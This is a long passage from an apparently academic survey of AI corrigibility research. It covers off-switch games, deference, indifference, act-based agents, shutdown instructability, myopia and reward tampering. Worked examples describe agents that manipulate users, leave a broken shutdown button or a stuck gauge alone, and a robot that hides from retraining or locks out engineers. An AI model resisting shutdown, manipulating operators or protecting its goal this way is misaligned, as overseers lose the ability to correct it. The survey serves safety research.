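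The arithmetic partly supports the commenter. A press from a human who errs 10% of the time multiplies the odds that the action is bad by nine. If the human's mistakes are independent, a robot that starts at p = 0.95 falls to about 0.68 after one press and 0.19 after a second, and ten presses would provide more than 30 bits of evidence. But two presses by someone who has misunderstood the plan are not independent, so the robot may explain away the second as it did the first. The commenter's remedy also requires an agent that can come up with the missing hypothesis, which the gardener cannot do.

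### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference independent of what the agent believes. The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which the agent and the human observe different things and the agent can send messages. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

- **Deference:** +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
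- **Switch access:** a penalty equal to any change that the agent's move makes to the expected chance that the off switch works.
- **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything that the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact:** a penalty equal to the average change that the move makes to a set of side measures, such as whether the power supply stays intact.
- **Task:** the base goal, with a value between −B and B.

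The weights decrease down the list, with gaps large enough that the task cannot outweigh the other terms. If B = 10 and every irreversible action incurs an impact penalty of at least 0.5, then weights of 120, 100, 60, 50 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference term by 2, which adds 240 after weighting. Acting could gain at most 120 + 50 + 20 = 190 from truthfulness, impact and the task combined.

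At p = 0.95, with a human who errs 20% of the time, the uncertain robot acts. Nayebi's agent waits, although waiting lowers its expected task value by 1.5, and it would wait even at p = 1. The problem of fully updated deference does not arise, because the agent's reason to wait does not depend on the human knowing better. The construction also avoids an odd result that Nayebi cites from Garber and colleagues. When the agent and the human have different information, telling the human more can make an uncertain agent less willing to wait, because the decision to wait conveys information.

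Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal agent of this kind waits for the human whenever it can, leaves the switch as it was, tells no lies and minimises its impact. Within those limits, it pursues the task. People may still come to harm, since the agent inherits the human's errors. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that the human presses the switch whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

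A trained system would only approximate the five terms, so Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when they contain errors. With the weights above and perfect planning, the bound is 0.96 times the largest error in the agent's total utility. If that error is 0.02, the chance of failure stays below 2%. An error of 1 is small for a total that can vary by 530, but it raises the bound to 96%, which guarantees almost nothing. The bound depends on the largest error over every possible history, whereas training usually controls only the average error. Raising all the weights would widen the safety margins, but it would also magnify errors in the terms they multiply.

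As stated in the 2025 paper, the theorem for many rounds covers only very impatient agents. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible task value. One of the margins is always smaller than the weight on low impact, and M is always more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9, which means the agent values a reward one step later at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but γ must still be below 1/9 because wider gaps also increase M.

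The many-round theorem assumes that the agent's successors, meaning any processes it launches, inherit the same five terms. If an attacker rewrites those terms, no general method can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. That problem, determining whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops, has no general solution. Nayebi proves that checking the agent over a limited number of steps is feasible.

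Nayebi's agent is also a poor helper. Its switch-access term penalises change in either direction. If the cable to the switch is loose, plugging it in raises the chance that the switch works from 0 to 1, which lowers the agent's total by 100 even if the human has approved the repair. The agent also has no reason to mention the fault, because it gets the full truthfulness score by staying silent.

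In a 2026 revision of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the agent measures its impact by comparing the result of its move with what would have happened if it had done nothing, so changes that other people make no longer count against it. The revision also adds a side measure that records whether the agent's own terms and weights have stayed the same. Together, these changes discourage the agent from blocking an edit as well as from causing one. If the operators were about to rewrite its weights, stopping them would change what would otherwise have happened.

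### Act-based agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed act-based agents as a way to get active help as well as obedience. These agents choose each action according to what their overseer would want them to do now, rather than how well it serves a long-term goal. One version seeks the overseer's approval for each action.

The overseer's short-term preferences include preferences about the agent itself. For example, the overseer wants the shutdown button to work now, and wants to be told if it doesn't. If a loose cable disables the button, an agent that serves those preferences reports the fault without needing a special rule about shutdown buttons. It also accepts changes to its own goal, because the overseer wants those changes now.

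Christiano argues that act-based agents tend to become more corrigible over time. An ordinary agent builds successors that share its preferences, so if it has a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, it passes the distortion on, and its successors may add to it. An act-based agent with a slightly distorted copy still knows that the overseer would rather have an accurate one, so it tries to give its successors a better copy. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, because an agent that starts close enough to corrigibility moves closer. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* gives this as his reason for thinking that act-based agents are safer than agents that try to learn the whole of human values.

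Suppose an agent's copy is 20% wrong, and each new version removes half of the error it inherits and adds 2 percentage points of its own. The error falls to 12%, then to 8%, and eventually settles at 4%. If each version removed none of the inherited error, the total would rise by 2 points every time.

### Correcting one's own prior

The basin exists only if an agent is willing to correct its own prior about what people want. A standard Bayesian agent has no reason to do so. It treats what people tell it as evidence and weighs that evidence against the prior. Suppose an agent is 80% confident that a user wants her old files deleted, and she objects in a way that is nine times as likely if she wants to keep them. The agent's confidence falls to 31%. If it trusted her beliefs about her wishes more than its own beliefs about them, it would replace its prior with hers, and its confidence would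 fall to perhaps 1%.

evhub attributes this kind of replacement to a pre-prior, a belief about which priors to trust. He expects agents with pre-priors to be fairly easy to find, because most training should favour an agent that can correct its own biases. That is a reason to expect agents that revise their priors in general. It is a weaker reason to expect one that keeps trusting people about their own preferences, since training for accuracy would reward that trust only where people are in fact more accurate.

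He also thinks it matters which preferences the agent tries to learn. If designers aim it at everything people ultimately want, a small mistake gives it a different goal and no reason to correct the mistake. If they aim it at people's short-term preferences and get close enough, the preferences it learns will include a wish for it to learn them more accurately.

In a comment on evhub's post, Wei Dai asked what short-term preferences are and how anyone could verify that an agent had learned only those. He also doubted that serving them would protect people. Someone might not recognise that a resource is valuable, and so never ask the agent to secure it. Or she might be persuaded by an argument and not realise that she is no longer in control. An agent that served her preferences only as she understood them would not help her in either case, and it might lose out to AI systems that better understood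 what her long-term goals require. evhub conceded that he had no definition of act-based corrigibility that satisfied him.

### The hard problem of corrigibility

Yudkowsky's hard problem of corrigibility is to build an agent that thinks about itself as its programmers do. The programmers suspect that they made mistakes in building it, perhaps even in the parts it uses to look for mistakes. An agent that shared this suspicion would therefore accept correction, flag anything strange in its own reasoning, and avoid drastic actions that might result from a flaw.

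In the off-switch game, the robot is unsure whether its action is good but trusts the calculation it uses to decide whether to wait. Yudkowsky's agent would doubt that calculation too. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its reasoning is seriously flawed. Suppose also that a sound agent would decide to disable its off switch in 1 in 10,000 cases, and a flawed agent in 1 in 10. If the agent reaches that decision, the probability that it is flawed rises to about 99%. It should then stop and ask, however convincing its argument for disabling the switch looks.

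But this doubt can fade. An agent that examines its reasoning and fixes the flaws it finds may conclude that the chance of a remaining flaw is only 0.01%. If it then made the same decision to disable the switch, it would still be 91% sure that its reasoning was sound. This is fully updated deference again, except that the agent has stopped doubting its reasoning rather than its knowledge of what people want.

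Gillen compares Yudkowsky's agent to a rule utilitarian, who follows rules that generally have good consequences instead of judging each act by its own consequences. Anyone who fully trusted her own judgement of consequences would do better to drop the rules. So a stable rule-follower must never become confident about certain parts of her reasoning, although she has to become confident about many other things. Gillen says it is easy to write down a toy prior containing a belief that never changes, but he thinks building a realistic, general-purpose reasoner with such a belief would be an impressive achievement.

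### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, called principals, to guide, correct and control them.

Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks earlier proposals failed because they added corrigibility to some other goal. An agent whose goal is to cure cancer has a reason to avoid shutdown, which works against any corrigibility its designers add. If corrigibility is the only goal, nothing competes with it. The agent works on a cure because its principal has asked for one, and it stops when the principal tells it to. Nayebi's agent, by contrast, still has a task of its own, which the terms with larger weights have to constrain.

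Harms expects his agent to stay correctable because its principal wants it to, and because the agent wants its principal to be in control. The agent does not need to believe that it may be flawed. Gillen sees a tension when the agent and its principal design the next version together. Only the principal's wishes stop the agent from "fixing" the new version to suit itself, so the agent has a strong incentive to let the principal make certain mistakes, or even to encourage them. To prevent this, Harms's proposal relies on a strict preference against manipulating the principal.

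Harms also wrote a formula for the principal's power, which the agent was supposed to maximise. He later withdrew it because he found that an agent maximising it would ruin the world. The formula applies to a principal who holds one set of values but acts on another. It scores the outcome by the values the principal acted on, then subtracts the score, by those same values, of what would have happened if the principal had acted on their real ones. It averages this difference over all the pairs of real and acted-on values that the principal might have.

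Suppose a principal is equally likely to want a park or a library. Each is worth 10 to someone who wants it and 0 to someone who wants the other. An agent that always builds what the principal asks for scores 10 − 0 = 10 when the two sets of values differ and 0 when they match, which averages 5. Another agent obeys requests that go against what the principal really wants, but wrecks the city when a request is sincere. A wrecked city is worth −100 by either set of values, so this agent scores 10 − (−100) = 110 when the values differ and 0 when they match, which averages 55. The second agent therefore scores higher under the formula, even though it would wreck the city, since people usually ask for what they want.

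Removing the subtracted term would fix this, but Harms saw another problem. If a request were ambiguous, the agent might do whatever suited most of the values the principal might have, such as gathering power until the ambiguity was resolved. He abandoned the formula but kept the proposal, which he still considers a more promising target than human values as a whole. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms noted that essentially no empirical work had followed and that nobody had published benchmarks or training runs.

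### Errors that testing misses

Harms's proposal also relied on the basin of attraction. He expected an almost-corrigible AI to help its makers correct the remaining flaws in its corrigibility. Gillen objects that this works only for flaws that somebody can detect.

The earlier example assumed that each version removes half of all the error it inherits. Suppose instead that tests reveal 15 of the original 20 points of error and miss the other 5. Each new version halves the visible error, then adds one visible point and one hidden point. After ten versions, the visible error has fallen from 15 to about 2, while the hidden error has risen from 5 to 15. The developers see steady improvement in the tests, although the total error has fallen only from 20 to 17.

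Gillen illustrates the difficulty with a shipbuilder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, but to prepare for the storm, the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake and how each part will respond. Developers can likewise test an AI while it has little power and has learned little on the job, but they need to know how it will behave after it has run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself.

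He argues that they have no such theory, and that their usual fix makes matters worse. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour from a trained system is to add examples of it to the training data and train against them. The behaviour goes away, but the developers cannot tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the system to pass the test. If they have only taught it to pass, they have also lost the evidence that anything was wrong.

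Gillen draws his examples of hidden errors from human psychology. A person may have a desire she never notices because she has no realistic way to satisfy it. She may follow habits that pleased her parents until she examines them and finds she does not endorse them. Or she may consult an imagined mentor only when she thinks the mentor knows more than she does, which is fully updated deference without any explicit calculation. An agent that deferred in this way would look deferential for years and then stop asking once it thought it knew more.

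One commenter asked why an agent could not notice a problem as it emerged and report it while it still wanted to. Gillen agreed that this could happen with gradual changes. For example, an agent might feel obliged to tell its overseer that it was beginning to know more than the overseer did. But he thought most changes would be too sudden, because an agent that stops endorsing a habit usually realises this at once. The commenter answered that people often lose religious faith in stages, with suspicions along the way. Gillen accepted the comparison, likening the developers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early, and agreed that this sometimes works.

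Another commenter expected the AI to supply more of the missing insight as it became more capable, and thought the process would converge as long as people and AI together made more progress than they lost. Gillen replied that the faults an almost-aligned agent would correct by itself were never the important ones. A third commenter largely agreed with Gillen but suggested that others might disagree because they think the lake resembles the ocean, and that a ship built to twice the strength the lake requires will be good enough.

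Harms has since accepted much of Gillen's criticism. He adds that two agents can behave alike but have very different designs. An agent might be hard to push into bad behaviour but still need an entirely new architecture to become fully corrigible, and a change that large could take it out of the basin.

Gillen's conclusion that this route is nearly certain to fail is less secure than his objection. He reached it by imagining faults that would pass every test and judging how plausible each one was. He admits that this method could overstate the risk because it rewards inventing far-fetched faults, though he thinks it may also miss real ones. He would be more optimistic if developers could read an AI's beliefs and desires and confirm that those were the ones it acted on. They could then run small experiments on its parts to learn something about how the whole system would behave later.

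## How the published classifications compare

Researchers sort corrigible agents by why they accept correction, by the technique that makes them accept it, by what happens inside them, by what can be proved about them, and by how much a good outcome depends on the AI rather than on its operators. These schemes group agents differently, which causes some of the arguments about what counts as corrigible.

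### Techniques and mechanisms

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sorts approaches to corrigibility by technique: indifference, ignorance (planning as if correction will not happen), uncertainty about the goal, and continuous testing. Continuous testing comes from Arnold and Scheutz, who propose monitoring an agent's behaviour on simulated ethics tests so that its operators notice misbehaviour early.

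The survey says there are three approaches but describes four. Continuous testing differs from the other three because it changes what the operators know but not the agent's motives. An agent that resists shutdown will still resist after it fails a test. But the other techniques need something like continuous testing, since an agent's willingness to stop is of little use if nobody notices a reason to stop it.

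Everitt and colleagues put safely interruptible learning rules under indifference and ordinary Q-learning under ignorance, but they cite a result by Armstrong that indifference and ignorance are equivalent in a certain sense. Their list does not include cooperation. They do discuss Christiano's approval-directed agents, but as a way to give an AI the right goal, which they treat as a separate problem.

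evhub sorts by the mechanism inside the agent. Besides indifference and act-based corrigibility, he discusses instrumental corrigibility, in which the agent's goal contains no description of what people want. Instead, the goal points to the part of the agent's world model that represents what they want, much as "the winner of the next election" picks out a person without naming her. The agent accepts correction because a correction tells it more about the thing it is pointing at, so this is a form of deference.

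evhub thinks this kind of pointing is unstable. Suppose an agent should serve its owner's satisfaction but points at the satisfaction she reports. The two match until the agent can influence her reports. After that, it does better by its own standards if she writes glowing reviews, and fixing the pointer would lower its score. Act-based corrigibility also uses a pointer, but it aims at short-term preferences, which include a preference for a better pointer. The two types therefore share much of their machinery and differ mainly in the target.

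### Formal guarantees

Carey and Everitt ignore the agent's insides and define corrigibility by behaviour. In their model, the agent acts, a human either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent acts again. Then the agent and all its successors either shut down or keep running. The outcome has some utility for the human, with 0 as the acceptable level. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

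- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and its successors shut down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing has lower expected utility than stopping, given what she can observe.
- Caution: stopping has an expected utility of at least 0.

In symbols, obedience is P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 means the human requests shutdown and S = 0 means the agent shuts down. The "do" means we imagine someone setting the request directly, so the condition also covers requests the human would never make. A weaker version, weak shutdown instructability, covers only the requests she does make.

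Caution closes a loophole that lets an agent avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent runs a hospital's power supply, and letting it continue is worth −10 but stopping it is worth −50. A vigilant human will let it continue. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) paraphrases caution as the condition that shutting down is never harmful, but the formula is weaker because it constrains only the average. If stopping is worth 1 on 99 days out of 100 and −50 on the other day, the average is 0.49 and the agent passes.

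Together, the conditions guarantee that the human does not lose on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which the caution condition requires to be worth at least 0 on average.

A second property, shutdown alignment, requires an agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, given what the human can observe, whether or not she asks it to. Suppose a chatbot's conversation is worth 1 to the half of its users who enjoy it and −1 to the half who don't. If the chatbot leaves them free to decide and stops when they ask, it averages 0.5. Carey and Everitt also describe a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they request. If the manipulation reverses every request,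 this chatbot stops for exactly the users who dislike it and also averages 0.5. Both chatbots are shutdown aligned, but only the honest one is shutdown instructable.

The difference matters if people change their minds. Using a definition from Alexander Turner, Carey and Everitt call an agent non-obstructive if having it around would still be at least as good as shutting it down after people's values and behaviour changed in specified ways. If the manipulated users came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot would score −1, against 0 for shutdown, so it is obstructive.

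Carey and Everitt prove how the properties relate:

- Every shutdown-instructable agent is shutdown aligned.
- A shutdown-aligned agent is weakly shutdown instructable if it is cautious, does not always shut down, controls its own shutdown, and is uncertain enough about human values. It must be unable to rule out that stopping is better whenever the human asks it to stop or fails to be vigilant.
- An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves a vigilant human vigilant.
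- A shutdown-aligned agent can be obstructive.

The third result explains why the conditions require certainty. If the agent would ignore a request in even one situation, we can imagine a human who makes that request and for whom being ignored is a disaster. However, non-obstruction does not require caution, so a non-obstructive agent may still make itself indispensable.

Shutdown instructability covers most of the 2015 requirements. A shutdown request must take effect, so the agent can't leave the button broken, and its successors must stop too. But shutdown instructability only partly rules out manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the total effect was good. The property also depends on the particular human as well as the agent, so an agent that has it with an attentive supervisor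 might lose it with a tired one.

Carey and Everitt see an advantage in their definition being easier to test than one that refers to the agent's intentions. evhub, by contrast, wanted a mechanism because testing behaviour alone would mean trying every input. Both have a point, because one failed test shows that an agent is not obedient, but passing any number of tests doesn't show that it would obey every possible request.

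The definitions also don't provide a practical way to build such an agent. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to the three conditions, but two of these, vigilance and caution, depend on the human's true utility function. They admit that designers who had that function could simply tell an agent to maximise it.

### How much rests with the AI

An informal scheme from online discussions of alignment ranks corrigible systems by how much a good outcome depends on the AI itself. The lowest level contains systems that follow orders because they are too limited to do much else. The second contains capable agents that leave parts of the world out of their planning, including myopic agents. The third contains agents that want to stay limited and build only limited successors. The fourth contains agents that regard themselves as unfinished and possibly flawed,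 as in Yudkowsky's "hard problem of corrigibility". The highest level is full value alignment, where an AI asks questions and accepts shutdown because it understands that people would want it to.

This ranks agents by trust rather than safety. The robot in the off-switch game belongs near the top because the outcome depends on its beliefs about human values, although it stops deferring once it is sure enough of those values. An agent at the bottom needs no such beliefs, but it may leave that category just by becoming more capable.

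Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* advises against relying on the higher levels alone. Even if an AI could learn one central principle of corrigibility from a manageable amount of data, testing it thoroughly would be difficult. The AI might seem corrigible while less capable than people, then reconsider the principle once it became more intelligent and behave in extreme ways. The article therefore recommends keeping many particular safeguards, such as a suspend button and conservative planning, and treating the central principle as a second line of defence.

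### Disputes over the labels

In the comments on evhub's post, Wei Dai objected that act-based corrigibility seemed to be a way to achieve corrigibility, by building an agent that respects people's short-term preferences, rather than a kind of corrigibility in the 2015 sense. After discussing it with evhub and another researcher, Abram Demski, Dai reported that evhub used the term for both the method and the kind of corrigibility it would produce if it worked. The three looked for better terms and found none, so Dai suggested spelling out whichever meaning one intended.

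He later found it hard to keep believing that the label would confuse people, because the usage seemed more reasonable as he got used to evhub's meaning. He called this a revealing case of the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how clear one's meaning is to others. His change of mind is a weak reason to drop the objection, since someone who has already learned what a phrase means can't easily judge whether it confuses newcomers. The distinction between the method and the property still matters because the method can fail to produce the property. If an overseer doesn't care whether the shutdown button works, an agent that serves her short-term preferences has no reason to repair it.

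The other argument began when Hjalmar Wijk explained why he had long preferred instrumental corrigibility. An agent that points correctly at what people want has reason to improve communication, avoid coercion and build successors that do the same, without anyone specifying these things separately. Demski replied that this was alignment, not corrigibility. Researchers had coined the second term as a contrast to the first, he said, because getting the pointer right was so fragile. David Krueger thought that there were at least three concepts:

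- An aligned agent in the classic sense has the correct goal represented inside it.
- An agent can also be aligned by having a pointer to a correct goal that is represented elsewhere, for example in a human partner's mind.
- Corrigibility is "something else", which he did not define.

Krueger is right to distinguish a copy of people's wishes from a pointer to them. Suppose a town wants a park this year and a library next year. An agent with a perfect copy of this year's wishes has reason to stop the town from changing its plans, whereas an agent that points to the town's current wishes will switch to the library. But Demski is right that people want corrigibility mainly in case the pointer is wrong, and Wijk himself said that the benefits last only as long as the pointer is correct. The manipulative chatbot also falls short of that purpose, since it stops for the right users but disregards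 what they tell it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* defines corrigibility as a property of goals rather than agents. A goal is corrigible if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. The 2026 version refers to changes requested through designated channels, so somebody must decide whose corrections count. This definition is weaker than the 2015 one because an indifferent agent that doesn't repair a broken shutdown button can satisfy it.

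### Five cases

The table below applies the three types to three standard examples: utility indifference, the uncertain robot from the off-switch game, and an act-based agent.

| Case | Indifference | Deference | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody presses the button | Stops | Stops, unless it trusts its own judgement more | Stops |
| The button is broken | Leaves it broken if a repair costs anything | Repairs it while a press could still teach it something | Reports the fault unasked |
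| The operator is about to decide on false information | Stays silent if speaking costs anything | Speaks up while it needs the operator's decision | Speaks up |
| The agent builds a successor | Builds the cheapest one, stoppable or not | Builds a stoppable one while it values the operator's judgement | Builds one that the operator can correct |
| Its idea of what people want is slightly wrong | Keeps the mistake until somebody corrects it | May become sure of the mistake and stop deferring | Tries to find the mistake and asks for help |

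When the button is pressed, deference is the only type of corrigibility that fails, and only in the version where the agent defers because it is uncertain. The agent in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* stops no matter how certain it is, because it ranks deference above its task.

**The button is broken, or the agent builds a successor.** The compensation in utility indifference causes the indifferent agent's failures in these two cases. Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, another form of indifference, avoids them. Its agent adds two scores: how well its base goal would go if nobody requested shutdown, and how well shutdown would go if somebody did. It ignores its own influence on which happens. In the earlier construction project, machinery that halts on command would score 9.9 + 2 = 11.9 and machinery that ignores commands would score 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the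 agent builds the kind that halts.

Causal indifference can also give the agent a reason to repair the button, depending on which event its designers have it imagine. If the agent imagines the operator making a request, it plugs in a loose cable, because otherwise the request wouldn't take effect. It has no such reason if it imagines the signal arriving at its own end of the cable, since the loose connection then makes no difference.

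The deferring robot has less reason to repair the button or build a stoppable successor as it becomes more confident in its own judgment. Nayebi's agent has a reason to preserve access to the switch however confident it is, but its successors are safe only on the assumption that they inherit its priorities. The cooperating agent reports the fault and builds a correctable successor because its operators want to stay in control.

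Neither form of indifference helps when the operator has false information. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which an act that may mislead the operator also raises the agent's ordinary reward. Both kinds of indifferent agent take the act and then obey whatever the operator requests. The human's expected utility is −¼, which is worse than shutting the agent down at the start.

An uncertain robot has a reason to explain its plan to the human. Suppose it is 60% sure of its action and explaining the plan would cut her error rate from 20% to 5%. Waiting for her decision would then be worth 5.5 instead of 4, so the robot would give up as much as 1.5 to explain. If the robot is 95% sure, explaining gains it nothing, because acting at once and waiting for the better-informed human are both worth 9.

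Such a robot may even mislead her itself. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent can distort a person's report of which of three options she prefers, and then try to decode it. The agent scores more than the ⅔ an honest, obedient agent would get if it is right about how the distortion works, but −⅔ if it is wrong.

Not manipulating an operator is also different from making sure that she can give good instructions. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* includes an argument that corrigibility looks promising only if researchers can show that the first leads to the second, and that they should otherwise work on obedience, vigilance and caution directly.

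Even a vigilant operator may fail to stop a system when she should. Suppose that running a boiler is worth 10 on nine days out of ten and −50 on the tenth, when the pressure is too high, and that stopping it is worth 0. With a working gauge, the operator stops the boiler on the bad day and averages 9. If the gauge always reads normal, running the boiler is worth 4 on average given what she can see, so she counts as vigilant even if she never stops it. An agent could therefore leave the gauge stuck and still be shutdown instructable. A cooperating agent would tell her about the gauge, though it might unintentionally mislead her if it were mistaken about the pressure.

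When an agent is slightly wrong about what people want, indifference does best in one respect, because the agent's willingness to be corrected does not depend on understanding people. An indifferent stamp collector that should have been collecting coins will accept the correction no matter how wrong its goal was, though it will make no effort to find the mistake itself.

The other two types accept correction because of what they believe about people, so a mistake in those beliefs can make them less willing to accept it. The gardener ignored its owner's shouts because it was certain she wanted the meadow mowed. A cooperating agent will usually welcome help with a mistake about its task. But if it wrongly believes that its operators don't want to hear about minor faults, it will stop reporting them, and the operators may assume that everything is working.

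## What it means for an agent to be myopic

An agent may also not interfere with its operators because it does not consider the consequences of their corrections. Researchers call such agents myopic, or short-sighted. But they use the word for several limits on what an agent considers, and an agent can have one without the others.

### Limits in time

A reinforcement-learning agent usually tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, but when the discount factor γ is 0, it maximises only the present reward, rₜ. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and evhub call such an agent "time-limited myopic" and describe it as having a discount rate of zero. This may confuse readers who know the phrase from economics, where a discount rate of zero means that future rewards count as much as present ones.

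An agent with a small discount factor can still act for the sake of a distant reward if the reward is large enough, unlike an agent with a factor of 0. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, so the agent would not give up a reward of 1 now to gain 10 then, but it would to gain 2,000. An agent with a fixed horizon ignores all rewards beyond the cut-off, however large. A discount factor of 0 is equivalent to a horizon of one step.

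How far ahead a myopic agent looks depends on whether its horizon is one action, one episode or a period of clock time. An action may be a motor command that takes a tenth of a second or an email that takes a minute to write. An agent that cares only about the reward for its present action may still care about later events if that reward depends on them. For example, if the agent's owner waits a week for a reply before scoring the email, the agent has a reason to consider what happens during that week.

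Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode need not match one conversation or working session. If developers reward a model separately for doing a task and for checking its work, those are different episodes. If they give one score to the combined output of fifty sessions, all fifty belong to the same episode. Discounting applies only within an episode, so an agent that doesn't discount (γ = 1) can care equally about every step until the episode ends and not at all about the next episode.

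Episodes also differ in length. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers episodes of five minutes, a month and a year. An agent that wants reward on a month-long episode has a reason to help seize control of the reward process if the effort pays off within the month. A month is still much shorter than the indefinite future, and no training process on Earth can directly punish an agent for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion.

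A short horizon limits how far ahead an agent looks, but not how strongly it pursues its goal within that time. In a comment on evhub's post, Abram Demski observed that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in half a second if this helped it achieve its goal in the next half second. The designers would have to make the horizon too short for this to be possible, and he asked how short that would need to be.

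### Reward on the episode and return on the action

Redwood Research distinguishes two aims that a model might acquire in training. A model that seeks reward on the episode chooses actions that increase the reward for the whole episode. A model that seeks return on the action chooses each action only to increase the return that training uses to reinforce that action.

Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return, so the two models behave identically, and such training gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

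An agent that seeks return on its current action can behave differently from one that seeks total return when different actions earn different returns. Suppose a cleaning robot moves the chairs and then mops, and an overseer scores the two actions separately. Stacking the chairs neatly lowers the score for moving them by 2 but raises the score for mopping by 5. If training reinforces each action only by its own score, a robot that seeks return on the current action leaves the chairs scattered, while a robot that seeks the highest total score stacks them for a net gain of 3.

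### Myopia about future objectives

An agent can also look far ahead while ignoring future changes to its own objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) models this with an agent whose reward function is part of the world, where the agent or its user can change it.

A causal diagram of the agent's situation has a node for each action, each state of the world, each reward, and the reward function in force at each step. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to one of its rewards, and even then the incentive is not certain.

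The path for a standard agent that maximises whatever reward it receives is short:

first action → next reward function → next reward

The agent can gain by rewriting its reward function to give higher scores. To remove this path, designers can make the agent judge all future states by the reward function it has now. A rewritten function would then give the agent no extra reward by its present standard. But the new function would still guide what the agent does later, which leaves a longer path:

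first action → next reward function → second action → later state → reward by the present function

An agent that takes this path into account has a reason to preserve its reward function, just as the stamp collector had a reason to block the switch to bottle caps. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency, the tendency of an agent with a changing objective to undo its own earlier work.

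A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function will determine all its later actions. This removes the arrow from the next reward function to the second action. The first action can still change the next reward function, but no path leads from that function to a reward, so the agent has no incentive to change or protect it. This is myopia about future objectives, and a form of what Everitt, Lea and Hutter call ignorance.

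Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. The agent corrects the function if it walks over the user's square. It can also switch the value of rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1 by standing on two other squares.

- The standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds.
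- The TI-considering agent avoids the user and the two switches, and collects rocks.
- The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor touches the switches. It gets corrected and collects diamonds.

The last result depends partly on where the user is standing, because the TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor seeks correction. If the user stood in a corner far from every rock, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks.

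The proof also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world rather than on later reward functions. The first assumption would fail if other agents could read the reward function, and the agent might then change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The claim that the TI-considering agent only ever wants to preserve its reward function requires the further assumption that the function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

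An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function can waste effort. It may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, spend as many clearing them out to make room for diamonds. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. They also cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents and that some variants of Sarsa may produce TI-considering ones, which fits the earlier example of the robot in the yard.

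### A robot due for retraining tonight

Suppose a cleaning robot assigns a value of 1 to each clean floor. At midnight, engineers will retrain it to trim hedges. If it kept its present goal, it would clean 300 floors over the next year. If it hid from the engineers, it would clean one fewer floor today.

A robot that plans a year ahead and considers changes to its goal hides to prevent such a change, because hiding means cleaning one fewer floor now but 300 more later. A robot that plans equally far ahead but ignores changes to its goal expects to clean those 300 floors whether or not it hides, so it has no reason to give up a floor by hiding. It may still spend an hour this afternoon sealing the floors to make them easier to clean next year, even though by then its goal will have been changed to trimming hedges.

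Now suppose the robot's horizon is the end of its shift at 6 p.m. Next year's 300 floors no longer count, so the robot has no reason to hide from the engineers at midnight. But if they arrive at noon, retraining would stop it from cleaning the five floors it could clean that afternoon. The robot will lock them out if doing so means cleaning only one fewer floor.

| Robot | Seals the floors for next year | Hides from retraining at midnight | Locks out engineers who come at noon |
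|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a year ahead, considers changes to its goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plans a year ahead, ignores changes to its goal | Yes | No | No |
| Plans until 6 p.m., considers changes to its goal | No | No | Yes |
| Plans until 6 p.m., ignores changes to its goal | No | No | No |

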